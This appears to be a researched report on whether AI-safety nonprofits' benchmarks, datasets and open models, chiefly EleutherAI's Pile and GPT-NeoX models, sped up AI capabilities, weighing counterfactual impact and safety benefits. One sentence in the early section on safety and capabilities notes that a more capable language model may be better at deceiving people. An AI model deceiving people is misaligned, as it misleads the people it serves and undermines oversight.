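# Whether benchmarks and open models from AI safety nonprofits sped up AI capabilities

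## What capabilities spillover is and how it can be judged

Some of the most widely used tools in machine-learning research came from people who feared what AI might do. EleutherAI, then a loose group of volunteers, built the Pile, a large body of text for training language models, and later trained and released free models in the style of OpenAI's GPT-3. Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), led the work on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that became a standard benchmark for language models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, publishes "time horizons", which estimate how long a task an agent can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. Critics, many of whom share the makers' fears, think that such work brought powerful AI closer and advanced capabilities more than safety. The makers reply that it sped up AI only slightly, that others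 would soon have built the same things, and that the work was necessary for safety research and public understanding.

EleutherAI dates its start to July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. It became a nonprofit research institute only in early 2023, after releasing its best-known models. *Why Release a Large Language Model?* gives EleutherAI's main reason for releasing them, which is that some important safety research needs direct access to a large model and few researchers had it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) combines research with training and advocacy, according to its *About us* page. Its researchers build tests partly because a good test turns a vague goal into one that many people can work on. METR wants governments, companies and the public to have evidence early enough to act on it, because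 it thinks humanity could lose control of AI systems that are broadly more capable than people.

### The terms of the dispute

*General capabilities* are abilities useful for almost any task, such as reasoning, prediction, planning and following instructions. *Capabilities spillover* is faster progress in those abilities that results from safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call it a "capabilities externality". In their explanation, a researcher who wants to improve on model A's score on some measure of safety could produce model B, which scores higher but is otherwise no more able than A, or model C, which scores higher but is also more able all round. C's extra general ability is the spillover. In one of their examples, a researcher trains a language model on its users' preferences, perhaps to make it respect human wishes, but users prefer smarter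 models, so the training tends to produce smarter models.

Model C's greater ability can both help and harm safety. According to the AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities*, a more capable language model is better at avoiding harmful answers, but it may also be better at deceiving people.

*Differential progress* is progress in safety measured relative to progress in general capabilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the broader idea behind it in the book *Superintelligence*. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later developed that idea into a principle that policymakers should speed up technologies that reduce risk and delay those that raise it. They cite climate policy as a precedent because it deliberately promoted low-emission technologies. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to AI systems, comparing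 a system's safety properties with its overall capabilities.

In *AI Safety Research*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) commits not to pursue work that makes a model safer by making it more capable in general. The same catalogue lists several of CAIS's own tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, under "Capability Benchmark". This need not contradict the commitment, because an exam can measure an ability without raising it. But if developers then train their models to do well on the exam, the ability may rise, and much of the argument about benchmarks depends on how often that happens and how much the ability improves.

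The last term, *counterfactual impact*, is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the artifact. It is harder to judge than the other terms because the second scenario never happened.

### Why speed might count as a cost

The critics think the world is not ready for very powerful AI and that getting ready takes calendar time. *A note about differential technological development* uses a toy model of this to challenge a common defence of research, that it is good on net if it advances alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) more than it advances capabilities. The scarce resource in the model is serial time, because some research consists of steps that must follow one another, and extra staff cannot shorten it. Suppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, is 26 years off, and some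 line of work brings it two years closer. Safety research that must be done in sequence then loses two years, however much the same work helped the safety research that many people can do in parallel.

Many people reject, or only partly accept, the premise that speeding up AI capabilities is harmful. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves and that humanity will eventually need them to reach its full potential, but they advise safety researchers to leave capabilities work to the many others already doing it. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman said in a statement for the US Senate that the group's founders were motivated by how they saw OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3, which they felt had "stifled innovation" as well as research on the technology's limits and biases. Their view implies that some acceleration is beneficial.

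Another argument is that advancing capabilities faster now makes AI safer later. If existing systems have abilities that nobody has drawn out yet (an "overhang"), it may be better to draw them out early than to have them surprise everyone at once. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay from the safety-focused AI company Conjecture, treats this argument as dangerous. It objects partly that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify advancing capabilities.

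### Four channels

An artifact can supply an *input*, such as text, code or trained weights (the numbers that make up a finished model), which saves other developers the work of making their own. This speeds up the frontier only if the companies that train the most capable models use the input and don't already have something as good.

A benchmark can also give researchers a target. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a well-made test attracts many researchers by turning a loose aim into a definite problem they can make headway on. They mean this as advice for safety research, but it applies to tests of any subject. A team trying to raise a score can make a change, keep it if the score goes up, and repeat, which people in the field call hill-climbing. According to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), Google's chief executive advertised a score of 90.0% on MMLU for a version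 of its Gemini model, and Mark Zuckerberg was soon boasting that Meta's Llama was "already around 82 MMLU". These boasts show that the firms wanted high scores, but not that MMLU led them to build better models. They might have built the same models without it and advertised them with another benchmark.

Spillover can also happen through *investment*. A company or fund may put more money into AI because of a striking result, even if no engineer learns anything from it.

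Finally, an artifact or the project around it can train people. Someone who learns to train large models as a volunteer can later do the same work in a paid job. EleutherAI says that members of its community started or contributed to later efforts such as the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion, and CAIS reports about 500 students trained in AI safety. How much this channel matters depends on where these people go afterwards and who would otherwise have held their jobs.

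### A simple counterfactual model

Suppose an artifact had never appeared. Sooner or later something else would have done its job: a rival dataset, another exam, a private equivalent inside a company. Call the time until then the wait, W. Call s the share of frontier progress that depends on the artifact, in the sense that it would have stood still during the wait. Then the time gained, G, has a ceiling:

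G ≤ s × W

With the artifact, the frontier makes W months of ordinary progress in W months. Without it, the share of progress that depends on it, s, stops until a substitute arrives, so the frontier advances by only (1 − s) × W. The gap is s × W months, and it stays the same after the substitute arrives because progress then continues at the same pace in both cases. The formula gives an upper bound because researchers without the artifact usually make do with a worse dataset or turn to another problem, and they may catch up later.

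The numbers in this table are invented, purely to show how the model behaves.

| Invented artifact | Projects using it | Share (s) | Wait (W) | Most the frontier could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular open dataset | 10,000 | 2% | 3 months | about 2 days |
| Much-quoted exam | 2,000 | 20% | 1 month | about 6 days |
| Obscure training method | 5 | 15% | 24 months | about 3.6 months |

Nearly all users of the imaginary dataset are students, academics and small companies, and the frontier labs have their own text collections. Only five teams use the obscure method, but all five work at frontier labs, and nobody else was close to finding it. The method has 1/2,000 as many users as the dataset but speeds up capabilities progress 60 times as much.

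s is neither the fraction of researchers who use the artifact nor the fraction of a model's training text that came from it. If no frontier lab could proceed without some component, s would be 1, however small the component. If a lab used a dataset heavily but could have replaced it with its own in a week, the wait would be a week and the heavy use would hardly matter.

The model fits money and people less well, because they can change the pace itself and not just fill a gap. The discussion under Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* shows how much informed guesses can differ. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers.) One participant estimated that ChatGPT brought something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The reply was that ChatGPT had exposed a gap between what people believed about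 language models and what the models could do, and that this gap would have closed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, which was less than four months after ChatGPT. So the two sides could agree about the money and still disagree about the impact, because one of them thought the gap would have closed soon without ChatGPT.

Another comment thread on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* includes a guess that if ChatGPT raised total investment by 2–5%, AGI might come one to two weeks sooner. The commenter acknowledged that ChatGPT also had other accelerating effects. It is hard to see how a nonprofit's dataset or exam could have raised investment more than ChatGPT did, so if the guess is even roughly right, most such artifacts could have sped up AGI only modestly by attracting investment.

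### Would somebody else have done it?

The judgement therefore depends almost entirely on how long it would have taken someone else to produce the same work. Some general evidence suggests that such waits tend to be short. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that several people typically reach the same scientific discovery independently, because the growth of shared knowledge makes it more or less inevitable. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) tests this at scale. It treats papers as equivalent when they independently displace the same earlier work in later citations, and concludes that breakthroughs are usually multiple. This helps the makers' case a little, but citation patterns do not show how many months separate one discoverer from the next. A dataset is also not much like a discovery. Building one takes tedious labour that many people could do but few may want to, and a company that has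 built one may keep it to itself.

Christiano made a similar argument about RLHF, saying it was not that important commercially because simply imitating good examples worked nearly as well. Conjecture cites this as an example of the claim that pushing capabilities matters little if others will soon do similar work, and responds that the downsides are much greater than they may appear.

The model can miss the combined effect of similar releases, and that effect strengthens the critics' case. If ten groups are each about to release a similar dataset, removing any one of them changes little, so each group's counterfactual impact is close to zero. Yet the field may slow down noticeably if none of the ten releases its dataset. A judgement about one artifact therefore does not settle whether safety-minded people as a group should make such things.

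### Safety benefits are replaceable too

The same arithmetic applies to an artifact's benefits. In the invented example, 30% of safety progress might depend on the dataset. Independent safety researchers cannot use the frontier labs' private collections, so they would wait longer for a substitute, say 12 months. Safety research then gains up to 3.6 months, while the frontier gains about two days. If a second group was going to publish an equally good open dataset one month later, the safety gain drops to about nine days and the frontier's gain to well under one day.

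If someone else would have built the same thing anyway, releasing it did less harm and also less good. A maker who uses this argument to dismiss only the harm has to argue that the labs had a substitute and outsiders did not. That is at least plausible for open datasets and models. It is harder to argue for a published test, because labs and outsiders get it on the same day.

Critics can question how much benchmarks add to public understanding. In the February 2026 forum thread *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (EV is expected value), Michael Dickens guessed that politicians care less about benchmark results than about obvious abilities, such as Anthropic's Claude writing good code. If he is right, AI products can inform politicians in place of benchmarks, often after only a short delay.

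Subtracting two days from 3.6 months also doesn't give the net benefit, because every safety project loses those two days, including projects that never used the dataset. If the toy model of serial time is right, the net benefit depends heavily on whether the 3.6 months went to work that more people could have done in parallel or to work that had to be done in sequence.

### Why use is not impact

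EleutherAI reports that people have downloaded its models more than 100 million times and that its research has led to over 200 papers. Such figures are evidence of use, but they don't measure s or W, because a download counts the same whether the user would otherwise have abandoned the project or downloaded another model.

Citations have the same defect and some of their own. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) reports a survey on breakthrough papers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science. Some of the works these papers cited had not inspired them and were included only to place them in their field, while work that did matter to the idea might go uncited. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023) finds that once a discovery becomes common knowledge, authors name it without citing the original paper, and that this hidden credit increases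 the more they discuss the discovery. Citation counts also leave out uses that never appear in a paper, such as when a chief executive quotes an MMLU score on stage or a company trains on an open dataset and publishes no account of its training data.

Better counting would not close the gap. *The dynamically changing publication universe as a reference point* (2018) compared countries' actual citation scores with their scores in a counterfactual world where China's share of scientific publishing had not grown. The method worked only for whole countries, and according to the paper, nobody can deduce the counterfactual state of a single publication. For a single dataset, model or exam, any estimate of the share and the wait has to be based on which frontier labs used it, what they already had, and how soon a rival appeared.

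## The Pile as open training data

EleutherAI released the Pile at the end of 2020, less than six months after the group's founders opened their Discord server. The Pile is pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns to predict the next word. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives the dataset's size as 825 GiB and estimates that 97.4% of it is English. EleutherAI counted about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in it, roughly as many as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

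### What went into it

The Pile combines 22 collections of text. The largest is Pile-CC, a sample of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that goes back to 2008. The next largest are biomedical papers, a set of books called Books3, web pages that Reddit users recommended, scientific preprints and computer code from GitHub. The smaller collections include patents, film subtitles, chat logs and emails that US investigators gathered from the energy company Enron. EleutherAI took seven of the collections almost unchanged from earlier work and prepared the other 15 itself.

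The Pile's makers repeated some collections so that models would train on the better text more often. A collection's weight is its share of the mix after repetition, which totals 1,254 GiB. PubMed Central, the source of the biomedical papers, has 90 GiB of text that appears twice, so its weight is 14.4%. Wikipedia appears three times but is so small that its weight is only 1.5%. Pile-CC appears only once, so its share falls from 28% of the raw text to 18% of the mix. Books3 makes up 12% of the mix.

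EleutherAI cleaned each collection differently. Common Crawl's ready-made plain text is full of menus and page footers, so EleutherAI extracted the main text from the original pages with a program called jusText. It then used a classifier to score each page by how much it resembled pages Reddit users had recommended, and kept about 24% of the pages using a partly random cut-off. For code, the team took only GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, dropped files over 100 kB, and drew 95 GiB at random from the 631 GiB it had collected. It left out the US Congressional Record because it found so much extremely racist material there.

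To find out whether this mixture was better than plain web text, Gao and colleagues trained three models of the same design, each with 1.3 billion parameters. One learned from the Pile, one from the English part of CC-100 (a filtered corpus made from Common Crawl) and one from unfiltered Common Crawl text. They cut each corpus to about 40 GB so that size could not explain a difference. Their main measure was the number of bits a model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it has not seen:

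bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × ℓ / ln 2

Here ℓ is the model's average loss per token, which measures how badly the model predicts text. A lower result is better. Counting per byte allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

On held-out text from the Pile, the Pile model scored 0.94, the raw Common Crawl model 1.13 and the CC-100 model 1.33 (lower is better). On GitHub code, the Pile model scored 0.56 and the CC-100 model 1.65. But the Pile model had an advantage because it had trained on exactly these kinds of text. On LAMBADA, an outside test of guessing the last word of a passage, it got 50.1% right, against 49.7% for the CC-100 model. The experiment is good evidence that the Pile taught models code, mathematics and academic writing that web text mostly lacked, but weak evidence that it made models better in general. Gao and colleagues also did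 not test the Pile against C4, a filtered web corpus from Google, although they name it as one of the two public datasets most comparable to the Pile.

### Why EleutherAI published it

The stated reasons for building the Pile were mostly practical. Developers needed increasing amounts of text and were taking most of it from Common Crawl, while earlier research suggested that more varied text would help models handle unfamiliar subjects. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) adds that data derived from web crawls was the only single source of human-written text on this scale. The underlying goal was to replicate GPT-3. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), the volunteers wanted the public to be able to study such a model, partly so that its dangers would not stay hidden inside companies.

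Gao and colleagues also addressed the critics' objection before most of them had raised it. Their paper's section on the acceleration of AI timelines cites Bostrom's argument that hastening powerful AI may be undesirable while nobody knows how to align it. They "accept the reality that the Pile could potentially accelerate AI timelines" and offer three replies. First, competition and curiosity make it very hard, perhaps impossible, to halt technological development. Second, alignment is an experimental problem that people can only solve by building systems, testing them and surviving the failures. Third, powerful models will have to be able to read morally objectionable text without adopting it in what they write, so purging the training data is an unproductive way to address that problem.

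None of these arguments fully answers the objection. Even if nobody can halt a technology, what people publish may affect how soon it arrives, and the critics object to it arriving sooner. The claim about objectionable text defends the Pile's contents and has little to do with speed. The argument about experiments is the most relevant, but it works only if the Pile let people do alignment experiments that they could not otherwise have done. Connor Leahy, who wrote the paper's analysis of alignment, left in 2022 to found Conjecture, which later published the essay against accelerating problems one is trying to solve.

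### Who trained on it

EleutherAI trained its own models, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, on the Pile. Biderman and colleagues also list Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and Wu Dao, from a Beijing research institute, as trained partly on the Pile, but they don't give its share of either model's training data. For four models from larger companies or frontier labs, the developers published enough to calculate that share or at least a limit on it.

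Among them, NVIDIA and Microsoft used the Pile most heavily, in a joint project to train MT-NLG. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes the model, which had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and slightly beat it on LAMBADA. The developers picked the 11 Pile collections they thought best, which together made up 61.5% of the training mix by weight. Books3 alone made up 14.3%. To get more web text, they downloaded two newer Common Crawl snapshots with a tool that Leo Gao had put online, and filtered them much as EleutherAI had when making Pile-CC.

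Meta used the Pile in OPT-175B, its 2022 attempt to match GPT-3 and let researchers study the result. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, used eight of the Pile's collections and dropped the others, mainly because those made training unstable in smaller trial models. They found the Pile "particularly full of duplicate documents" and advised later users to clean it further. They don't report what share of OPT's training data came from the Pile. *Amplifying Training Data Exposure through Fine-Tuning with Pseudo-Labeled Memberships* (2024), by outside researchers, reconstructs OPT's data and gives token counts for five of the eight collections, totaling about 76 billion. That would be about 42% of OPT's corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens. The Pile's true share could be lower, because Meta removed duplicates, or higher, because the total omits three collections.

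Meta's first LLaMA model, released the next year, depended on the Pile much less. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports using only Books3 from it. Books3 and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg together made up 4.5% of the training mix. If the Gutenberg part was about as large as the one in the Pile, Books3 alone made up roughly 4%. Meta filtered most of its web text itself and took 15% of the mix from C4.

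Anthropic was a new company when it published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early study of how to make a language model helpful and honest. Filtered Common Crawl text made up 55% of the natural-language training data, and books from the internet made up 32%. Most of the remaining 13% came from the Pile. Biderman and colleagues also list Pile-CC among the parts Anthropic used, so some of the Common Crawl text may have come from there, though Pile-CC has only about 50 billion tokens and Anthropic had 220 billion tokens of Common Crawl.

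So the critics are right that companies at or near the frontier used the Pile, and in one case it supplied most of the training mix.

### What the frontier labs would have used instead

OpenAI finished GPT-3 before the Pile existed, using two book collections and a web corpus that it never released. *Understanding LLMs* (2024) still listed all three as unavailable. Touvron and colleagues write that most strong models relied on private or undocumented data. They suggest that LLaMA did worse on MMLU than models such as DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM because it was trained on only 177 GB of books and academic papers, while those models had up to 2 TB of books. The private book collections at these labs were much larger than the Pile's. Anthropic had 128 billion tokens of books, about five times what NVIDIA and Microsoft counted in the Pile's Books3.

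Public corpora existed too, and more followed.

| Corpus | First public | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | 750 GB | Filtered web pages from one month's crawl |
| CC-100, English part | 2019–20 | 300 GiB | Web pages, filtered for likeness to Wikipedia |
| The Pile | December 2020 | 825 GiB | 22 collections, mostly not web crawls |
| RefinedWeb, public part | 2023 | about 500 GB | Filtered web pages |
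| Dolma | 2023 | 3 trillion tokens | Web pages, code, papers, books |
| Common Pile | 2025 | 7.6 TB | 30 collections, openly licensed or out of copyright |

*MultiLegalPile* (2023) gives the size and date of C4, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives those of the public part of RefinedWeb, the main training data for the open model Falcon. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus, released in 2023, that has ten times as many tokens as the Pile.

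MT-NLG, which drew 61.5% of its training mix from the Pile, is the hardest case for EleutherAI's defenders. Without the Pile, NVIDIA and Microsoft would have had to replace that data. They could process web text themselves, since they got about 150 billion tokens from two Common Crawl snapshots. Most of the other collections came from public websites that anyone could download. Books3 would probably have been available anyway, because the programmer Shawn Presser had made it before the Pile came out, and Biderman and colleagues call it "a pre-existing collection". Volunteers, most of whom had day jobs, built the whole Pile in under six months. A paid team would surely have needed less time, perhaps one to three months, and could have done the work while engineers prepared the rest of the project. That estimate is a guess, but the work is unlikely to have taken a year.

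A delay to MT-NLG also would not have delayed the whole frontier by as much. In the simple model, W for this project might be a couple of months, but s, the share of all frontier progress that would have stopped in the meantime, was far below 61.5%. OpenAI, DeepMind and Google were training their own models on their own data and did not have to wait.

The argument is a little different for LLaMA because Meta wanted to release the weights and so restricted itself to public data, which ruled out using a private library instead. Touvron and colleagues evidently thought books mattered, and without Books3 their model might have scored lower on tests of knowledge. But here too, Meta could have got Books3 from Presser's own release, so the Pile deserves little of the credit or blame for its presence in LLaMA.

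Critics can also argue that the Pile spread a method for filtering web text. If NVIDIA and Microsoft learned from it, others may have too without mentioning it. But EleutherAI had taken much of the method from the labs' own published work. Its classifier, its partly random cut-off and its practice of repeating the better collections all followed OpenAI's description of how it prepared GPT-3's training data. Some details were new, such as extracting text from the original pages, and may have saved other teams a few weeks of trial and error.

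Later evidence suggests that the Pile's particular mixture was not essential. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) compared identical models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on FineWeb, a recent corpus of carefully filtered web pages, did best on most of the tests. Developers without the Pile could therefore have matched or exceeded its results on such tests by filtering web pages better, although the field took some years to work out how, and the tests did not cover code.

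### Universities and small companies

People outside the big companies had fewer alternatives. They could download CC-100 immediately, but its English part was about a third of the Pile's size and held only web pages. C4 was large enough, but Gao and colleagues say preparing it took immense computing power. Its maintainers recommended renting a cloud service to do it. Nobody offered a large ready-made mixture of web text, books, code and scientific papers.

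The next widely used open mixture of that kind was probably RedPajama, which imitated LLaMA's training data and appeared in 2023, a little over two years after the Pile. Without the Pile, somebody would probably have made one sooner, because few people had a reason to build a rival while the Pile was free to download. But the later projects could learn from the Pile and might have taken longer without it. The Pile seems to have saved outsiders between six months and two years, and a company like NVIDIA one to three months.

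EleutherAI's defence relies on this gap. How much the gap mattered for safety depends on what the outsiders did with the Pile. Some of them did work that requires open data. To check whether a model is reciting its training text, a researcher needs that text, and the outside reconstruction of OPT's data was part of a study of how attackers can make models reveal more of what they have memorised. By January 2022, Biderman and colleagues could list six papers on the properties of Pile-trained models.

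Other outsiders used the Pile simply to build good models. *MindLLM* (2023) describes small Chinese and English models trained for specialist uses, with the Pile as their main English source. The developers chose it partly because it "closely mirrors" the data behind closed models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. This is capabilities work, though far behind the frontier. Jurassic-1 is a more awkward example for EleutherAI, since AI21 Labs sold access to it in competition with OpenAI. If the Pile helped more companies enter the market, it may have added to the pressure on the leaders to move fast. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and the high cost of computing power probably kept out more competitors than a lack of text did.

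### Books3 and the takedowns

Books3 came from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Gao and colleagues acknowledged in a table in their paper that Books3 was public but that the books' authors had not consented to its use. They argued that US law allowed the use because it was non-commercial and turned the books into something with a different purpose. They also published the code for building the Pile so that users in other countries could leave out whatever their own laws forbade.

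Rights holders objected to the unlicensed text in the Pile. According to Kandpal and colleagues, this text led to takedowns under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that lets copyright owners demand the removal of material from the internet. A takedown removes a public copy but not the copies that companies have already downloaded. *YuLan* (2024) still lists Books3 among the training data of an open-source model. The takedowns therefore did little to reverse any help the Pile had given to capabilities, but they made the data harder to get for newcomers and for researchers who wanted to publish exactly what they had trained on.

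### The Common Pile

EleutherAI responded by building a new dataset, the Common Pile, from text that it had permission to share. It worked with researchers from a dozen other institutions, including the University of Toronto, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, and released the dataset in June 2025. Kandpal and colleagues' reasons for the project concern authors more than AI risk. They say that writers rarely consent to having their work used in training, that lawsuits against AI developers could bring damages in the billions, and that developers who train on unlicensed text cannot safely publish their datasets, which hampers research on memorisation and on how models learn.

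The team accepted only text that was out of copyright or carried a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose, which ruled out licences that forbid commercial use. It also tried to avoid "license laundering", where someone reposts a protected work under a free licence they had no right to grant, so it dropped several popular sources and hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels, from which it transcribed 1.1 million videos. For web pages, it searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices and manually checked the 1,000 largest sites, because a notice may apply only to a single photograph on the page. It excluded text written by language models.

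Kandpal and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a filtered version. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget, including the first LLaMA, on more than half of the tests. It was strong on code and on knowledge tests such as MMLU, and weaker on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, performed roughly as well as Llama 2, even though the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach that total. In the comparison of small models, those trained on the new corpus also beat those trained on the original Pile on all but two tests.

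These results are unlikely to speed up the frontier. The models matched systems that were about two years old, and Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model from 2025 trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. Frontier labs could already use all the text in the Common Pile, along with far more that was not openly licensed. Another collection of openly licensed text, Common Corpus, also existed by then and was nearly as large (7.4 TB to the Common Pile's 7.6 TB), though less of it was English and models trained on it did worse. In late 2026 EleutherAI still gave the Common Pile as its example of an open training corpus and named no successor.

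The Common Pile could matter more to the labs if courts made it too costly to train on unlicensed text. The labs would then need legally safe data, and EleutherAI and its partners would have shown that such data can produce a decent model. Even so, rich companies could gather the same public sources themselves and pay publishers for the rest, which most universities could not afford to do.

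## GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

Besides building the Pile, EleutherAI planned to train a model on it that was as close to GPT-3 as the group could get, and to release the weights openly. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in mid-2020 but kept the model on its own servers. It gave developers access through a paid interface (an API) and licensed the model itself only to Microsoft. According to VentureBeat, EleutherAI began as "something of a joke", when Leahy suggested on a machine-learning Discord server that someone should try to replicate GPT-3.

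Computing power was the main obstacle. The volunteers first used a Google programme that lends the company's AI chips to researchers, but they calculated that training a model of GPT-3's size on those chips would take more than two years. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's study of how AI researchers share their work, reports that by December 2020 the volunteers were ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner moving into cloud computing, offered to buy chips and let them train on those for free. CoreWeave had no staff who knew how to train large models, so in return EleutherAI would test its hardware and find out what such training needed. CoreWeave's customers would also get an open model to use. A global chip shortage delayed deliveries for months.

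### The models and how good they were

EleutherAI released GPT-Neo in March 2021, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-J, which Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki developed and trained on Google's chips, followed in June with 6 billion parameters. GPT-NeoX-20B, which the group trained on CoreWeave's hardware, came out in February 2022. At release, each was the largest English GPT-style model that anyone could download, apart from an older one that worked badly.

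*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the last and largest run. The 20-billion-parameter model was too big to train on one graphics chip (GPU), so the team spread each copy over eight GPUs and ran twelve copies in parallel for 1,830 hours, or about 11 weeks. The volunteers had planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, but they began a second because the model was still improving. More than once, they forgot to clear the disk that held saved versions of the model, which crashed the run.

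A common estimate of training compute allows six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-NeoX-20B, the formula gives 5.7 × 10²² operations. Multiplying the speed of the 96 GPUs by their running time gives a higher figure, 7.4 × 10²², probably because the GPUs repeated some calculations to save memory. The table shows the formula's result for each model. It includes MT-NLG, the NVIDIA and Microsoft model from the previous section, as an example of what the largest companies were training by then.

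| Model | Weights public | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Never | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 100% |
| GPT-Neo, larger version | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | 420 billion | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 2% |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6.05 billion | 402 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 5% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 18% |
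| MT-NLG | Never | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 270% |

Black and colleagues compared their models with Curie and DaVinci, two versions of GPT-3 sold by OpenAI. OpenAI had not confirmed their sizes, but the team assumed that Curie had 6.7 billion parameters and DaVinci had 175 billion. They also tested FairSeq 13B, an open model from Meta. The scores below are percentages of correct answers with no worked examples in the prompt.

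| Test | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX-20B | FairSeq 13B | Curie | DaVinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 69.3 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 51.8 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 50.5 | 59.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 19.6 | 40.9 |
| ARC, harder part (school science) | 34.0 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 33.4 | 43.5 |

GPT-J was about as good as Curie, and GPT-NeoX-20B usually scored between Curie and DaVinci. GPT-NeoX-20B beat DaVinci on a few tasks, such as subtracting two-digit numbers (68% against 58%). Black and colleagues suspect that it is good at arithmetic because the Pile contains many equations.

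When GPT-NeoX-20B came out, GPT-3 DaVinci was no longer the best closed model. DeepMind had announced Gopher two months earlier. In their paper on LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues later listed MMLU scores of 33.6% for GPT-NeoX-20B, 43.9% for GPT-3 DaVinci and 60.0% for Gopher, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### Did safety research need these models?

*Why Release a Large Language Model?* and the GPT-NeoX-20B paper both argued that releasing large models would help safety research. EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first AI able to transform the world would be a scaled-up version of existing models, built without any new scientific insight. If so, people could start studying its dangers while such models were still weak. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". Researchers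 needed the weights because interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model, and an API shows only what the model writes. They needed large models because some abilities, such as learning from examples in a prompt, only become noticeable at scale.

Leahy recalled that some alignment researchers told him GPT-2 was enough and asked him to name three experiments that needed a bigger model. He thought this missed the point, which was to study large models very closely and see what turned up.

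Researchers did use EleutherAI's models. David Bau's group used GPT-J in its work on finding and editing facts stored in a language model, and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, studied GPT-Neo models. Another team found that GPT-J was better at sums that were common in the Pile, its training data. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked this for GPT-3, because its training data was private.

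The partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B attracted less interest than the rest of the release. EleutherAI had saved one every 1,000 training steps so that others could study how the model developed, and offered them to anyone who asked. In its account of 2022, it reported "zero serious requests". The model's size may have put people off, since people were using EleutherAI's later Pythia models, which include much smaller ones, for the same kind of study within a week.

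Meta's later releases suggest that, without EleutherAI, outsiders would have waited about six months longer for a model like GPT-J and three months longer for one like GPT-NeoX-20B. Meta released its FairSeq models, one of them slightly larger than GPT-J, in December 2021, and OPT models larger than GPT-NeoX-20B in May 2022. Anyone who also needed the training data would have waited longer, because Meta did not release it. EleutherAI therefore gave safety researchers a fairly short head start, and a longer one in studying how training text shapes a model.

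### Had the GPT-3 paper already done the damage?

EleutherAI's best-known claim is that OpenAI did most (">99%") of GPT-3's damage the moment it published the paper. The paper showed that a simple, familiar design became much more capable when developers made it bigger, so anyone with enough money could do the same. Leahy compared this to the saying that the only secret of the nuclear bomb was that it was possible.

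The number is a figure of speech. Leahy gave it as 99.9% when Shevlane interviewed him, and neither he nor EleutherAI explained what they counted as damage or how they measured it.

The broader point held up well. Developers in China and South Korea announced models of GPT-3's size in the spring of 2021, and NVIDIA, Microsoft and DeepMind announced larger ones by the end of that year. None of them needed EleutherAI's weights. OpenAI had estimated its lead over such replications at about six months at best, but it was closer to a year. Wu Dao, one of EleutherAI's own examples of such models, is weaker evidence because its developers had used the Pile.

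EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers with donated hardware could build such a model, "then just about anyone can". Its own experience counts against this. After 19 months the group had a model with about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters, and only because a company bought the GPUs. Shevlane calls this barrier a "compute moat". When few organisations can afford to train a kind of model, they have more control over how people use it, and governments have fewer developers to regulate. Publishing a model's weights removes the barrier for everyone else, but only for that model.

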